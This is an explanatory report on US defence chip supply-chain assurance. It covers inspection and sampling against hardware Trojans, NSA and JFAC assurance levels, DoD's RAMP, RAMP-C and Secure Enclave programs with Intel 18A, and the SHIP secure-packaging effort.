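Laminography, the technique that Levi and Aeppli promote, tilts a flat sample in the beam so that researchers don't have to cut out a tiny piece. The Paul Scherrer Institute used it on a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The chip may still need some preparation. *BeST* (2026) describes a recent experiment at a research centre in Hamburg in which researchers thinned a commercial 40 nm microcontroller from the back before scanning it. A contractor couldn't simply install a chip thinned this way in a radar.

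The finest X-ray images also come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a large building. A chip factory investigating a fault needs an answer in about a day and can't send every sample to a synchrotron. The industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm in its own laboratories, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That work used a new detector to scan a region of a 130 nm chip more than 20 times faster than an earlier attempt, which had taken about 240 hours. However, the chip belonged to a generation that was new around 2001.

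Levi is more hopeful. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), he predicts that after a few upgrades, including a stronger X-ray beam, companies will be able to offer non-destructive reverse engineering of chips as a service, with resolution finer than a nanometre. The physics may well allow this, but his prediction is more about resolution than the time needed to image a whole die.

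### How many chips to inspect

If inspection destroys chips or takes weeks, a program can inspect only a sample. Suppose an attacker has altered a fraction f of a large delivery, and inspectors choose n chips at random. If they always recognise an altered chip when they see one, the chance that they miss all of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips have been altered, inspecting 300 leaves about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every altered chip. If 0.1 percent have been altered, the same confidence requires inspecting about 3,000. In general, the required sample is about 3 divided by the fraction of chips altered.

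Inspectors also miss some altered chips. If they recognise an altered chip with probability d, the chance of missing every one in the sample becomes (1 − fd)ⁿ. The blue team found half of the replaced 28 nm cells. If d is also one half, the sample needed for f = 1 percent doubles to about 600. This assumes that the misses are random. If the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, d is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

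A targeted attack is the worst case for sampling. Suppose an attacker alters 10 chips out of 100,000. Inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips to reduce the risk of missing all ten to 5 percent. The rule of thumb gives 30,000 because it doesn't account for inspectors never drawing the same chip twice. If examining a chip destroys it, the program loses about a quarter of its order and still can't be sure that the remaining chips are unaltered.

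Tampering with a mask is much easier to catch because the change appears throughout the lot, so one chip is enough if the inspection can resolve the change. If a mask holds several copies of a small chip, however, an attacker could alter just one of them. With 20 copies, 5 percent of the chips would carry the change, and a random sample would need 59 chips for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. Inspectors who know each die's position on the mask need only 20 chips, one from each position. This problem hardly arises for an accelerator, since one compute die nearly fills the mask.

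A dishonest foundry could also make a second set of masks and use it for one wafer in a hundred. The altered chips would again make up 1 percent of the delivery, but they would all come from the same wafers. Inspectors would then do better to take one die from every wafer than to choose dies at random from the delivery.

These calculations show that inspection discourages attackers from changing the mask, which would reach every customer but leave evidence in every chip. Altering only a few chips leaves little evidence, but the attacker then has to get them to the right customer, which depends more on how chips are delivered than on how they are made.

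### When an inspector works for the attacker

The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of NSA, Air Force, Navy and Army laboratories, wrote DoD's guidance for field-programmable gate arrays. The version for the most sensitive systems, which require the highest level of assurance, assumes that at least one person with a security clearance, possibly an inspector, is working for the enemy. NSA published it in June 2023.

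JFAC relies on inspection because DoD has no control over the factories, most of which are foreign-owned. The program starts by checking each device's cryptographic identity. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can read out, and proves it has the key by answering a random challenge. This check exposes a copy made in another factory, but not a Trojan added in the genuine one, because the altered chip would still have a genuine key.

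The program therefore takes a random sample of the devices and examines them inside and out, using X-rays to look for anything hidden in the package. For at least one device, a laboratory has to strip the die, photograph every layer and compare the pictures with a reference. If the laboratory can't do this for every layer, it may work from the back and image only the transistors, contacts and first layer of metal. If a package holds several dies, the laboratory should examine all of them. Under the guidance, programs should contact JFAC about chips too advanced for current reverse engineering.

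Stripping one chip makes sense as a check for changes to the mask, since these affect every chip made from it, but it gives almost no protection against changes to a few individual chips. As the reference for comparison, the guidance accepts either the vendor's layout file or a sample chip directly from the vendor. If the foundry altered the mask before the vendor received any chips, the sample chip would contain the same Trojan as the stripped chip, and only a comparison with the layout file would reveal it.

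JFAC also tries to prevent a compromised insider from influencing the result. A machine can choose the sample, or several people can choose it and then check that the same parts reach the laboratory. The laboratory could throw the parts away and send back photographs of a good chip, so the program should ask for the remains of the chips. It can also include parts it knows are bad, or give the work to a second laboratory. JFAC admits that these steps make false reports harder but do not rule them out.

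The procedure cannot detect a Trojan that was already in the design, because the layout contains the Trojan too, so the chip matches it, and no clean reference exists. The guidance directs programs to consult JFAC in that case.

### From measurement to policy

The broader approach, which DoD calls quantifiable assurance, is to judge a chip by measured evidence about it and its production instead of by its maker's accreditation. In its 2022 vision for microelectronics, the department promised "measurably secure" chips, and a demonstration project called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance has tried out the idea, according to the National Academies.

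How much evidence a program needs depends on what the chip is for. In July 2022, NSA defined three levels of assurance. At level 1, a failure would reduce the government's capabilities but leave the essential ones available. At level 2, a failure would have grave consequences, but backup systems could take over. At level 3, a failure could threaten the existence of the US government and spread quickly through other military systems.

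A program first picks a level for a whole system, such as an aircraft, and then for each of its parts. In an aircraft at level 3, a radar chip whose failure would end the mission stays at level 3. A part whose failure would cause only an acceptable loss of performance can drop to level 2, and a part with a negligible role can drop to level 1, as long as an attacker couldn't use it to reach something more important.

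Each level also describes the attacks that a program has to stop. NSA sorts attacks by the access, technology and investment they require, and by what the attacker would gain. At level 3, the attacker can get into several well-guarded parts of the supply chain, develop technology that doesn't exist yet but looks feasible, and draw on a national effort. This detail makes the levels more useful than a general call for security, because a program can check whether its tests would stop a particular attack.

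The levels still don't measure how likely the tests are to succeed, whereas TRUST asked its contractors for probabilities of detection and false alarm. A program reaches level 3 by carrying out the measures listed in the guidance, and JFAC gives no estimate of the chance that a Trojan remains.

Guidance on custom chips (ASICs) has also come slowly. NSA published advice for gate arrays at levels 2 and 3 in 2023, but it published none for ASICs until August 2026, and that advice covers only level 1. NSA plans three reports in the series, according to Jamison, so guidance for the two more demanding levels is still to come.

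The Department of Defense (DoD) added evidence-based assurance to its formal rules on 27 June 2025, when it issued DoD Instruction 5200.50. The instruction still requires DoD organisations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". It lists three acceptable approaches, which an organisation can use alone or in combination: accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, and other risk-based methods approved by the head of the organisation.

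The instruction defines evidence-based assurance as justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence and data. The evidence can include the origin of licensed circuit blocks, the chip's security features, test results and precautions against counterfeits. It can also include the use of an accredited supplier, although the instruction also treats accreditation as a separate approach.

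This gives programs much more freedom than the older instruction on custom chips, 5200.44, which treats a purchase outside the accredited list as an exception. But the newer instruction drops the word "quantifiable" and sets no minimum sample, detection rate or acceptable risk. DMEA is responsible for writing the criteria. Until those are public, outsiders can't tell whether a chip that passes on evidence is as safe as one from an accredited plant, or how anyone would compare the two.

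### Evidence or accreditation

The argument for change is mainly about access. In a 2017 report published by NDIA, an industry working group concluded that accreditation can't work at advanced nodes because few suitable plants could qualify. The top category requires a clearance for secret work, which rules out most foreign factories. The group proposed three trust levels, based on how much damage a compromised chip could do and how dangerous its surroundings would be. The program office would choose the level, and the contractor would submit a plan for reaching it. Most of this resembles what NSA and DoD later adopted.

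But the group said accredited foundries must still make any chip whose logic has to stay secret. Inspection happens after the foundry has received the layout, so even a perfect inspection can't undo a leak. The group thought relatively few new chips would need this protection, because designers increasingly put their sensitive algorithms in software. A designer could also move the secret part of a circuit to a separate chip and send only that chip to an accredited foundry.

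The National Academies committee wanted to go further. It recommended continuing with quantifiable assurance, loosening the rules against making custom chips in commercial plants, and letting program managers weigh the risks with expert advice. It acknowledged that DoD would have to accept more risk than it has in the past, and did not claim that evidence could replace accreditation without any loss. The committee thought that falling years behind in technology was also a danger, possibly a greater one.

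NSA takes the more cautious position in its 2026 advice on ASICs. As Rambus points out, the advice adds checks to the accreditation rules without replacing them.

A program that can use both an accredited plant and chip inspection is better off using both, because they catch different attacks. The plant's guards and custody records make it hard to slip ten altered chips into a delivery of 100,000, and inspecting a sample would probably miss them. Comparing chips with the layout file can reveal a mask change made by a cleared engineer, which would not show up in custody records. Neither method helps much against a Trojan in the original design.

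Programs that need the most advanced chips can rarely choose between using a trusted factory and checking the chips. The most advanced plant with a public Category 1A accreditation makes 12 nm chips, so a program that needs denser chips has to rely mostly on evidence from checking them, and that evidence gets weaker as the chips get denser. Published comparisons of whole circuits with their layouts go no further than 28 nm and an area of about two square millimetres. At 7 nm, the sharpest X-ray images cover only a few micrometres.

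## Leading-edge fabrication in a commercial plant: RAMP, RAMP-C and Secure Enclave

Since 2020 DoD has tried to get past the 12 nm limit of its accredited plants by paying commercial companies to open modern design systems and factories to defence customers. People often confuse three of these efforts because their dates overlap, they share many of the same contractors, and two have nearly the same name.

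| | RAMP | RAMP-C | Secure Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | Secure ways to design chips for commercial foundries | Design tools, circuit blocks, test chips and prototypes on Intel 18A | Protected production in Intel's plants |
| First award | Autumn 2020 | August 2021 | September 2024 |
| Lead company | Microsoft | Intel | Intel |
| Published value | $24.5 million for the first awards to Microsoft and IBM | None at the time of award | Up to $3 billion |
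| Known result | Three chip designs sent to foundries | Prototypes; Intel announced completion in July 2026 | No customer products named as of July 2026 |

RAMP stands for Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes, and the C in RAMP-C stands for Commercial. In 2021 Intel presented the two programs as stages in one production chain. Contractors would design chips in RAMP and fabricate them through RAMP-C, and another program, SHIP, would package and test them.

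Not all the design work from RAMP could carry over to RAMP-C. Intel's part in RAMP was to make chips on Intel 16, an older process, while RAMP-C focused on 18A. A layout drawn for one process doesn't work on another, so a contractor with an Intel 16 design from RAMP would have to lay it out again for 18A.

### RAMP: designing for a factory DoD doesn't control

RAMP concentrated on the step in which engineers turn a netlist into a layout. The Department of Defense (DoD) chose this step because it depends closely on the particular factory, according to the department's *Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes using Advanced Commercial Capabilities (RAMP) Project Phase 1* (2021). An engineer laying out the radar chip needs the foundry's confidential design rules, and the foundry needs the finished layout. When DoD announced the first awards, it said its previous security model had "severely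 limited our ability to work with leading-edge firms". DoD wanted RAMP to show that the department could use advanced commercial technology without depending on a closed, secure factory.

Microsoft and IBM shared the first $24.5 million. IBM described its part in AIwire's *IBM Selected for DoD Award to Advance Microelectronics Design Capabilities* (2020). Qualcomm, which designs phone chips but owns no foundry, joined on 30 December 2020 to explain how it assures its own products and how DoD could adapt them. In August 2021 DoD picked Microsoft for the second phase. Microsoft brought in the contractors BAE Systems and Raytheon, the foundries Intel and GlobalFoundries, and the main suppliers of chip-design software.

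Microsoft hosted the design tools in Azure Government, its cloud for US government customers. BAE and Raytheon engineers used them to design three chips, then sent the layouts to the foundries through the same cloud. According to Microsoft, no one had designed and delivered such chips this way before. A BAE manager said that simulations ran three times faster and her team got extra computing power in hours rather than the months it could have taken to buy its own machines.

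There is less evidence on security. The system collected data for DoD's quantifiable assurance project, and a Raytheon vice president said this had revealed several ways to protect the company's design, but did not name them. Microsoft's account shows that contractors can design a sensitive chip in a protected cloud, but it ends when the designs went to manufacturing and gives no test results for the finished chips.

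A secure cloud protects the design only until the foundry receives it, and RAMP did little about what happens after that.

### What is new in Intel 18A

Intel 18A, the process at the centre of RAMP-C, changes both the transistors and the wiring. In the previous type of advanced transistor, current flows through an upright fin, and the gate that switches it on and off touches the fin on three sides. In 18A's transistors, which Intel calls RibbonFET, current flows through a stack of thin horizontal ribbons. The gate wraps all the way around each ribbon, so less current leaks through when the transistor is off. Intel's new wiring design, PowerVia, moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which shortens the power's path.

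Intel's *Advancing microelectronics for aerospace, defense, and government* (2026), a brochure for defence customers, compares 18A with Intel 16, an older process. It reports that 18A is up to twice as fast at the same power, uses as little as one-fifth of the power at the same speed, and fits up to ten times as much circuitry into the same area. These are Intel's internal figures, and Intel 16 is easy to beat, so they don't show how 18A compares with TSMC's newest technology. But the comparison is fair for a contractor whose current chips come from an older process.

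Large radars are one reason those contractors care. Each radar element needs a converter that turns radio signals into numbers. Intel expects 18A, together with new circuit designs, to cut each channel's power use from 5 watts to 1. In a radar with 2,000 elements, that would save up to 8,000 watts, which an aircraft would otherwise have to generate and then remove as heat.

By June 2026, Intel had begun risk production, meaning early manufacture before full qualification, of 18A-P, an improved version of its 18A process. The new version is meant to deliver 9 percent more performance at the same power, according to Roach (2026), in *Intel’s performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production*. The yield on 18A had reached 70 percent by November, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*.

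### RAMP-C: from design kit to prototype

The program's contracting body announced the first RAMP-C awards, to Intel and Qualcomm, on 30 August 2021. Brett Hamilton, the program's technical lead, said in NSTXL's *DoD and S2MARTS Impacting the Microelectronics Ecosystem* (2021) that DoD wanted assured access to design and manufacturing below 7 nm for AI, radar, electronic warfare and autonomous systems.

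TechRadar's *Intel, Qualcomm will design advanced chips for US military* noted that the contract's value, its length and Qualcomm's role were all unclear at the time. Intel later listed Qualcomm as a customer. The cost is still hard to work out from the defence budget. According to HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*, the budget line that funds both RAMP programs came to about $3.7 billion from 2018 to 2024, but it also covers packaging, radiation-hardened chips and much else.

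Much of the work went into making Intel usable as a foundry. Intel had launched its foundry business only in 2021, after decades of making mostly chips it had designed itself. Outside customers need a design kit, software that works with it, and a library of tested circuit blocks. Intel (2024) credits the first phase of RAMP-C with laying the groundwork for that business. DoD was therefore subsidising a commercial supplier as well as buying access for its own contractors. It did so deliberately, because its orders are too small to keep a plant busy without commercial customers.

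In the first phase, Intel planned the process and its yields, while companies such as Cadence and Synopsys helped prepare the tools and circuit blocks. If the radar contractor had joined at the beginning, it would have studied an early design kit and worked out which parts of its chip would benefit most. Intel was still developing 18A, so the kit's rules could change and force the contractor to redo some of its work.

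In the second phase, the contractor would have designed a test chip. Engineers use test chips to find out how a manufacturing process behaves before they commit a product to it. A typical test chip holds memory blocks, short chains of logic gates, and sensors that measure speed and leakage. The contractor would have sent the final layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and compared the finished chips with its simulations. If the radar's converter had turned out noisier than expected, the contractor could have changed the design before paying for a full product.

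The third phase, which DoD awarded in April 2024, added product prototypes. The contractor could now tape out an early version of the radar chip itself and test whether it worked. An Intel vice president said that, for the first time in decades, government and defence customers would have a leading-edge process at the same time as commercial customers. DoD expected to demonstrate prototype production in 2025.

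That is a large improvement on the accredited plants. With RAMP-C, defence engineers were learning to use 18A before it reached mass production.

### Who took part, and what they made

The participants are public, but their chips mostly aren't.

Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM were among the first commercial customers. RAMP-C money paid for Nvidia and others to run test chips on 18A (James, 2026, *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2023 that the company was evaluating Intel-made test chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and Broadcom continue trialing Intel 18A test chips*). The contents of those chips are not public. A company can run test chips at several foundries without placing an order with any of them, so Nvidia's part in RAMP-C is no evidence that it plans to make a data-centre GPU on 18A.

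Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in the second phase as the first large defence customers. Intel said both would develop and tape out chips on 18A, but did not name a product or the weapon it would go into. Two smaller defence suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in the third phase. Intel said that phase included several tape-outs of product prototypes for commercial and defence customers, but did not break them down by company.

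Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for the gaps on the defence side, but it means nobody outside the program can judge how demanding the prototypes were. A small signal converter and a large processor would both count as a successful tape-out on 18A, but the processor would be much stronger evidence that the process is ready for large chips.

### Complete, but without named orders

On 28 July 2026 Intel announced that it had completed RAMP-C. (The announcement gives two start dates, September and October 2021.) Intel said customers had taped out and tested early product prototypes and could now move to high-volume production through Secure Enclave. Eric Makara, DoD's program manager for microelectronics, said the program had produced a leading-edge domestic technology and the tools to design for it.

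Intel did not name a production order, delivery date or quantity. Prototypes are cheap compared with production. Intel offers shared wafers for early designs, as TAPO does, but a production order usually requires its own masks, months of reliability testing and a commitment to buy. For a radar, the contractor would also have to redesign circuit boards and prove to the military that the new version works.

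A contractor might reasonably decide against production even after a successful prototype. In *Intel Secure Enclave* (Gleason), the general manager of Intel's government business acknowledges that cost and schedule often outweigh performance when defence programs decide whether to adopt a new process. Developing a custom chip can take years. RAMP-C gave contractors access to 18A but did not make their small orders more economical, and it is too early to say how many contractors will go on to production.

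### Secure Enclave: a protected route through a shared plant

DoD announced the Secure Enclave award on 16 September 2024. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes the goal as a complete production capability for the advanced chips the military needs. DoD manages the effort with the Commerce Department, and the first task order went to Intel.

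Intel's Gleason describes Secure Enclave as "a protected overlay in Intel’s commercial manufacturing environment", covering design, fabrication and advanced packaging. The program spans several plants and states, including Arizona, according to an unofficial account in Tom's Hardware. The name suggests a separate building, however, and an opinion piece in Federal Times (2024) called it a classified manufacturing facility.

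The budget also suggests a shared plant. In 2021 Intel expected its two new Arizona factories to cost about $20 billion. The $3 billion award would have covered 15 percent of that, and DoD would then have had to find enough work to keep a factory of its own running. Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave* similarly says that a separate military cleanroom would have cost too much.

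Intel has said very little about how the overlay separates defence products from everything else in the plant. Its brochure mentions strict controls on technical data, which US arms-export rules require, and specialist teams that support customers up to "highly classified programs". That implies some staff have security clearances, but Intel doesn't say how many or which steps they control.

The way a modern plant works suggests what the overlay would have to do. Automated carriers move wafers between machines in sealed pods, and software tells each machine which recipe to run. Few people touch a wafer, but more may have access to the data about it. A radar chip could plausibly travel through the plant under a coded lot number that only cleared employees could link to its customer. The same employees would prepare the mask data and review the test results. Reserving whole machines for defence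 work would separate it more thoroughly, but some cost well over $100 million each and would stand idle much of the time.

This is inference from general practice, and several important facts remain undisclosed:

- whether defence and commercial wafers share machines;
- who can open the layout files, and whether anyone logs changes to them;
- how Intel supervises outside engineers who service the equipment;
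- whether the mask shop and test laboratories are inside the protected route;
- how many wafers a month the route can handle.

Secrecy about some of this makes sense because a detailed description would help an attacker. But the last item is mainly a commercial matter, and any large customer would need to know it.

Being made in the United States isn't enough to make a chip eligible for defence work. Intel's brochure promotes a 12 nm process, developed with the Taiwanese company UMC, as a trusted source for government and defence customers because Intel will make it in Arizona. But a footnote says the process "is not eligible for U.S. defense-based applications". The brochure doesn't explain the contradiction.

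### How the overlay compares with Category 1A

Outsiders can read at least some of DMEA's requirements for accredited suppliers and see which companies have passed. Secure Enclave operates under a contract between Intel and the government, with no public criteria or certificate. It might be just as strict in practice, but outsiders have much less information with which to judge it.

Accredited companies pay for most of their own security, whereas under Secure Enclave the government pays for it in advance. That incentive probably explains why DoD could get a leading-edge manufacturer to take part.

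It is less clear whether Intel also holds accreditation. The July 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Intel's new space-grade Starfire chip is a Panther Lake SoC* says Intel Foundry has Trusted Foundry status, but doesn't say which plant, service or category this covers. Intel is the most likely candidate for the unnamed chipmaker in IBM's newer accreditation, and IBM was one of Intel's partners in RAMP-C. Intel may therefore qualify through IBM's services, its own accreditation, or both.

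If every step of the Intel route is accredited, a contractor can order its radar chip in the usual way. Otherwise, the program needs an exception or enough evidence to justify the chip under the 2025 instruction.

Secure Enclave is also a partial retreat from the thinking behind RAMP. In 2020 DoD set out to show that secure design and measured evidence could replace closed, secure fabrication. Four years later it was paying for a protected route inside the factory. DoD hasn't publicly explained the change, but one possible reason is that a protected route may keep a design secret, which inspection can't do.

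### The fight over who would pay

The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $52 billion for the American chip industry, didn't mention Secure Enclave. The Pentagon was originally going to contribute $2.5 billion to the program and the Commerce Department $1 billion. In early 2024 the Pentagon withdrew its share, leaving Commerce to pay the full $3.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon pulls out of Intel's $3.5 billion CHIPS Act grant*. Congress wrote that arrangement into the March 2024 spending law.

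Commerce objected because it was losing almost a tenth of its manufacturing grants to a single project it hadn't chosen. *Intel reaches deal to make chips for US military* (Hawkins and King, 2024) reported that the department scrapped a planned research program and rejected an application from Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment. Rival chipmakers, including DoD's trusted foundry, GlobalFoundries, were also unhappy, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by SemiWiki.

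In July 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California proposed cutting Secure Enclave to $1.5 billion by returning $2 billion to the general grant program (Lofgren, 2024, *Amendment to H.R. 9026, as Reported*). Intel's award two months later was worth up to $3 billion, so the cut evidently didn't happen.

The critics had good grounds to object to the procedure. Companies had prepared applications for a competitive program, and Congress then moved part of the money to a project that one company had promoted. But a competition might not have changed the result, because Intel was the only American company making leading-edge logic chips, and DoD was unlikely to give its most sensitive designs to TSMC or Samsung.

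On 22 August 2025, Intel announced that the US government would invest $8.9 billion in the company in return for 433.3 million new shares, a stake of 9.9 percent. The government used money it had already committed: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, which therefore accounted for more than a third of the purchase. Intel still had to deliver Secure Enclave, so the program's money now paid for both protected production and stock. The shares linked to the program went into escrow, to be released as the government made its payments.

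The government agreed to remain a passive owner with no board seat, so its shares give DoD no say in how Intel runs its plants. The warrants it also received may matter more for continuity of supply. They let the government buy a further 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. They wouldn't prevent a sale, but they would make one more expensive for Intel's other shareholders. DoD had no comparable protection when IBM sold its factories in 2014.

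The Secure Enclave award paid for a protected route, but a year or more later the Air Force, which runs the program office, was still looking for the route's first uses. According to HigherGov's *Microelectronics Secure Enclave*, the Air Force requested $105 million for 2026, partly to start pilot projects that would put advanced chips into important weapon systems. It planned to begin with meetings where companies could explain what investment they needed.

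### Starfire and the demand for small, efficient chips

Intel's Starfire, a spacecraft processor unveiled in July 2026, is the clearest public example of what government customers want from 18A. Intel derived it from Panther Lake, a commercial processor. The processor cores and a small AI unit are made on 18A and the graphics die on the older Intel 3 process, all in one package.

| | Low-power version | Performance version |
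|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 watts | 35 watts |
| AI operations per second | Up to 45 trillion | Up to 75 trillion |
| Top speed of the main cores | 1.0 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| Temperature range | −55 to 125 °C | −55 to 125 °C |

The low-power version does 60 percent as much AI work as the other on less than 30 percent of the power. That could easily make it the better choice for a satellite, where solar panels limit the available power and there is no air to carry away the heat.

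Starfire would replace a much older chip, BAE's RAD750, which has been the standard processor for American spacecraft. The RAD750 runs at 110 to 200 MHz, has 10.4 million transistors and is made on a 150 or 250 nm process. It flies on more than 150 spacecraft. A satellite with a Starfire could examine its own images for signs of a missile launch and send down only an alert, while one with a RAD750 would probably have to transmit far more raw data.

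The old chip survives radiation, which is an important advantage. Because 18A transistors are smaller, a passing particle can more easily flip a stored 0 to a 1. Intel had not finished testing Starfire for this when it announced the chip, but expected to finish by the end of September 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Readies Starfire Space Processor for Onboard Satellite AI*. It planned to supply samples in the same quarter.

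Intel hasn't said that Starfire came out of RAMP-C or that it will go through Secure Enclave. But Starfire suggests a cheaper way for the military to use a leading-edge process. Sales of commercial processors can cover most of the development cost, so government customers pay only for the changes that spaceflight requires. A contractor that designs a radar chip from scratch has no commercial sales to offset its development cost.

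A data-centre accelerator such as Rubin does hundreds of times as many operations per second as Starfire and draws far too much power for most satellites. Spacecraft also need few processors, but each has to work for ten years or more without repair. AI developers want very large numbers of chips, each with as much computing power as possible, and replace them every few years. Both kinds of chip can be made with the same process, but an AI developer would learn little from Starfire about whether a protected route could handle large dies in volume.

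## Secure packaging: the SHIP program

Even if Secure Enclave protects every die Intel makes, a defence processor may also contain dies from other companies. The company that packages these dies together handles every part of the finished device. DoD's main effort to secure packaging is SHIP (State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging), which pays two American companies to build custom packages for defence contractors using commercial production methods. "Heterogeneous" means the dies differ in function, maker or process node.

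### What a dishonest packager could do

Suppose the radar contractor splits its design into two dies, a converter that turns radio signals into numbers and a processor that analyses them. The packager receives both as bare, working circuits. It could swap the processor for an altered copy with the same outline and contacts, and nobody would see the difference once the package was closed. It could also report ten good dies as broken and keep them to sell or study.

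The packager could instead hide a small extra die beside the real ones, or run a wire to a contact that the designer meant to leave unconnected, such as a debugging port. Tapping the very fast lines between the converter and the processor would be harder than connecting to a slow debugging port, because an extra branch distorts a fast signal more.

DoD had few domestic packagers to choose from. The United States still led in the specialised materials used for radar chips, according to Microwave Journal's *Qorvo’s SHIP Assembly and Test Center*, but Asian plants did virtually all high-volume packaging. NSWC Crane (2019), the Navy laboratory that runs SHIP, gave counterfeit and cloned foreign parts as one reason for the program. One of its managers said that DoD had previously had no defined way to get secure advanced packaging from domestic industry.

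### A commercial line for small orders

Crane took less than 90 days to pick the first participants in 2019. Intel and Xilinx worked on digital packaging, while Keysight, GE Research, Qorvo and Northrop Grumman worked on packaging for radio-frequency (RF) chips. In 2020 the Department of Defense (DoD) continued with only Intel for digital and Qorvo for RF. DoD valued the two awards at $172.7 million in total. Microwave Journal valued Qorvo's four-year project at up to $75 million, which would leave about $98 million for Intel if both figures cover the same funding.

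DoD's orders are a poor match for a commercial packaging line. The department's research office, OUSD(R&E), describes them as low-volume and high-mix, meaning small numbers of many different devices. SHIP therefore keeps the line's standard process and changes only the dies that go into the package. Intel planned to combine special-purpose government chips with processors and programmable chips that it already sold. 3D InCites, a packaging trade site, reported in 2022 that the digital branch would also build a catalogue of available dies, designs and package types.

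The radar contractor could then take a programmable chip from the catalogue and pay to develop only the converter. Another contractor that needed the same converter could reuse the design. This makes a small order cheaper, although somebody still has to design and test each new package.

Qorvo already made modules of this kind in huge numbers, but it ran some of the processes offshore. Under SHIP, it was to bring those processes to its plant in Richardson, Texas, add new ones, and automate the work. McLellan (2022), in *CadenceLIVE Boston*, describes a design centre that gives customers a kit of software rules for each type of package, so that they don't design something the plant can't build. The centre was also meant to keep customers' projects separate. By October 2022 Qorvo had finished the kits for two types of package and was working on two more. The overall schedule ran to September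 2024.

DoD planned to use quantifiable assurance in both branches. Qorvo's Richardson site also held Category 1A accreditation for packaging, testing and fabrication at the time of the award, according to Microwave Journal's *Qorvo Wins US Government Project*. Qorvo expected to extend that accreditation to the new packaging centre.

### Inside the first digital prototype

Intel and Qorvo delivered their first prototypes to BAE Systems in Falls Church, Virginia, on 6 April 2023. Intel said it delivered its prototypes six quarters ahead of schedule. Its package, called MCP-1, is essentially the processing half of a radar or electronic-warfare receiver. *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package*, by Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues, describes the package's main parts. *Altera Agilex FPGAs and SoCs*, a table from the distributor Macnica, adds the package size and the number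 of bits per sample. The dies around the programmable chip are chiplets, small dies designed to work with others in one package.

| Part | Job | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable chip, Intel 10 nm | Analyses the signal | 1.4 million logic elements, 9,020 multipliers, 190 megabits of memory, four Arm processor cores |
| Converter chiplet | Turns radio signals into numbers and back | Four converters in each direction, up to 64 billion samples per second, 10 bits per sample |
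| Transceiver chiplet | Sends data to the rest of the system | 16 channels at 32 gigabits per second, or 12 at 58 |
| Whole package | Holds and connects the dies | 45 × 32, presumably in millimetres |

A converter needs at least two samples for each cycle of a radio wave, so 64 billion samples per second can cover a band 32 GHz wide. Most older receivers first shift the signal to a lower frequency, using several bulky analogue parts. MCP-1 can omit many of these parts, which probably accounts for much of the space and power it saves.

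Four converters at full speed would produce 4 × 64 billion × 10 bits, or about 2.6 terabits per second. That data has to reach the programmable chip without using much power, and ordinary package wiring is too coarse for this. Intel therefore uses a silicon bridge called EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). The bridge is a sliver of silicon less than 75 micrometres thick that sits in a cavity in the package base, with one die overlapping each end. An interposer, by contrast, runs beneath all the dies.

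The example bridge in the Intel work has four metal layers, two for signals and two for ground. Each wire is 2 micrometres wide with a 2-micrometre gap, so each signal layer fits 250 wires per millimetre. The bridge contains wiring but no transistors, which makes it much easier to inspect than a die. A trusted plant with old equipment could probably make it.

The chiplets communicate across the bridge through AIB (Advanced Interface Bus). *Altera delivers a Game-Changing Portfolio of Analog-Enabled Agilex 9 FPGAs Direct RF-Series* (Felix, 2022) describes AIB as a very wide parallel bus with simple timing. Intel published the specification, so other companies can build compatible dies. According to Intel, an earlier DARPA program called CHIPS (unrelated to the 2022 CHIPS Act) used AIB to join dies from GlobalFoundries, TSMC and Intel.

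*Intel Agilex 9 Direct RF-Series FPGAs with Integrated 64 Gsps Data Converters* (Esposito, 2023) gives AIB's limits as 1,920 wires and 960 gigabits per second, with a delay under 4 nanoseconds and 0.8 picojoules of energy per bit. At full speed, AIB uses only about 0.8 watts. The converters could produce 2.6 terabits per second, well above AIB's limit, but the converter chiplet can narrow the band before it sends the data, and customers can trade the number of channels against the width of each.

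Intel's claims about the overall saving are less precise. Poonjolai and colleagues conclude that MCP-1 improves size, weight and power by up to eight times compared with separate components, while Intel's announcement claimed an advantage of up to ten times over any other product on the market. Neither figure separates size, weight and power or gives the package's power in watts.

No units of the package failed Intel's durability tests. For each test, Intel exposed at least 135 units from three production lots to heat, humidity, or 1,000 temperature cycles between −55 and 125 °C. The true failure rate under those conditions is therefore probably below about 2 percent. The tests check for wear, so a package containing a dormant Trojan could pass all of them.

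### STAMP and the search for a weapon system

A weapons program can't make use of a working prototype if it has no budget or schedule for adopting it. DoD therefore announced STAMP (Stimulating Transition for Advanced Microelectronics Packaging) in November 2022 (NSTXL, *DoW Rapidly Transitioning Microelectronic Technology into Field through STAMP*, 2022). The program was meant to help contractors put four SHIP packages into military systems. DoD wanted each package "aligned with an existing DoD Program Office", according to briefing slides quoted by Munoz (2023).

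The clearest named application is the Navy's MH-60R helicopter. In April 2024, Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it would build an electronic defence system for the helicopter around MCP-2, the larger successor to MCP-1. MCP-2 has eight converters in each direction and nearly twice as many logic elements as MCP-1. Lockheed Martin planned to spend 18 months, until about October 2025, integrating the chip with its equipment, and said that testing and production through the helicopter program would follow.

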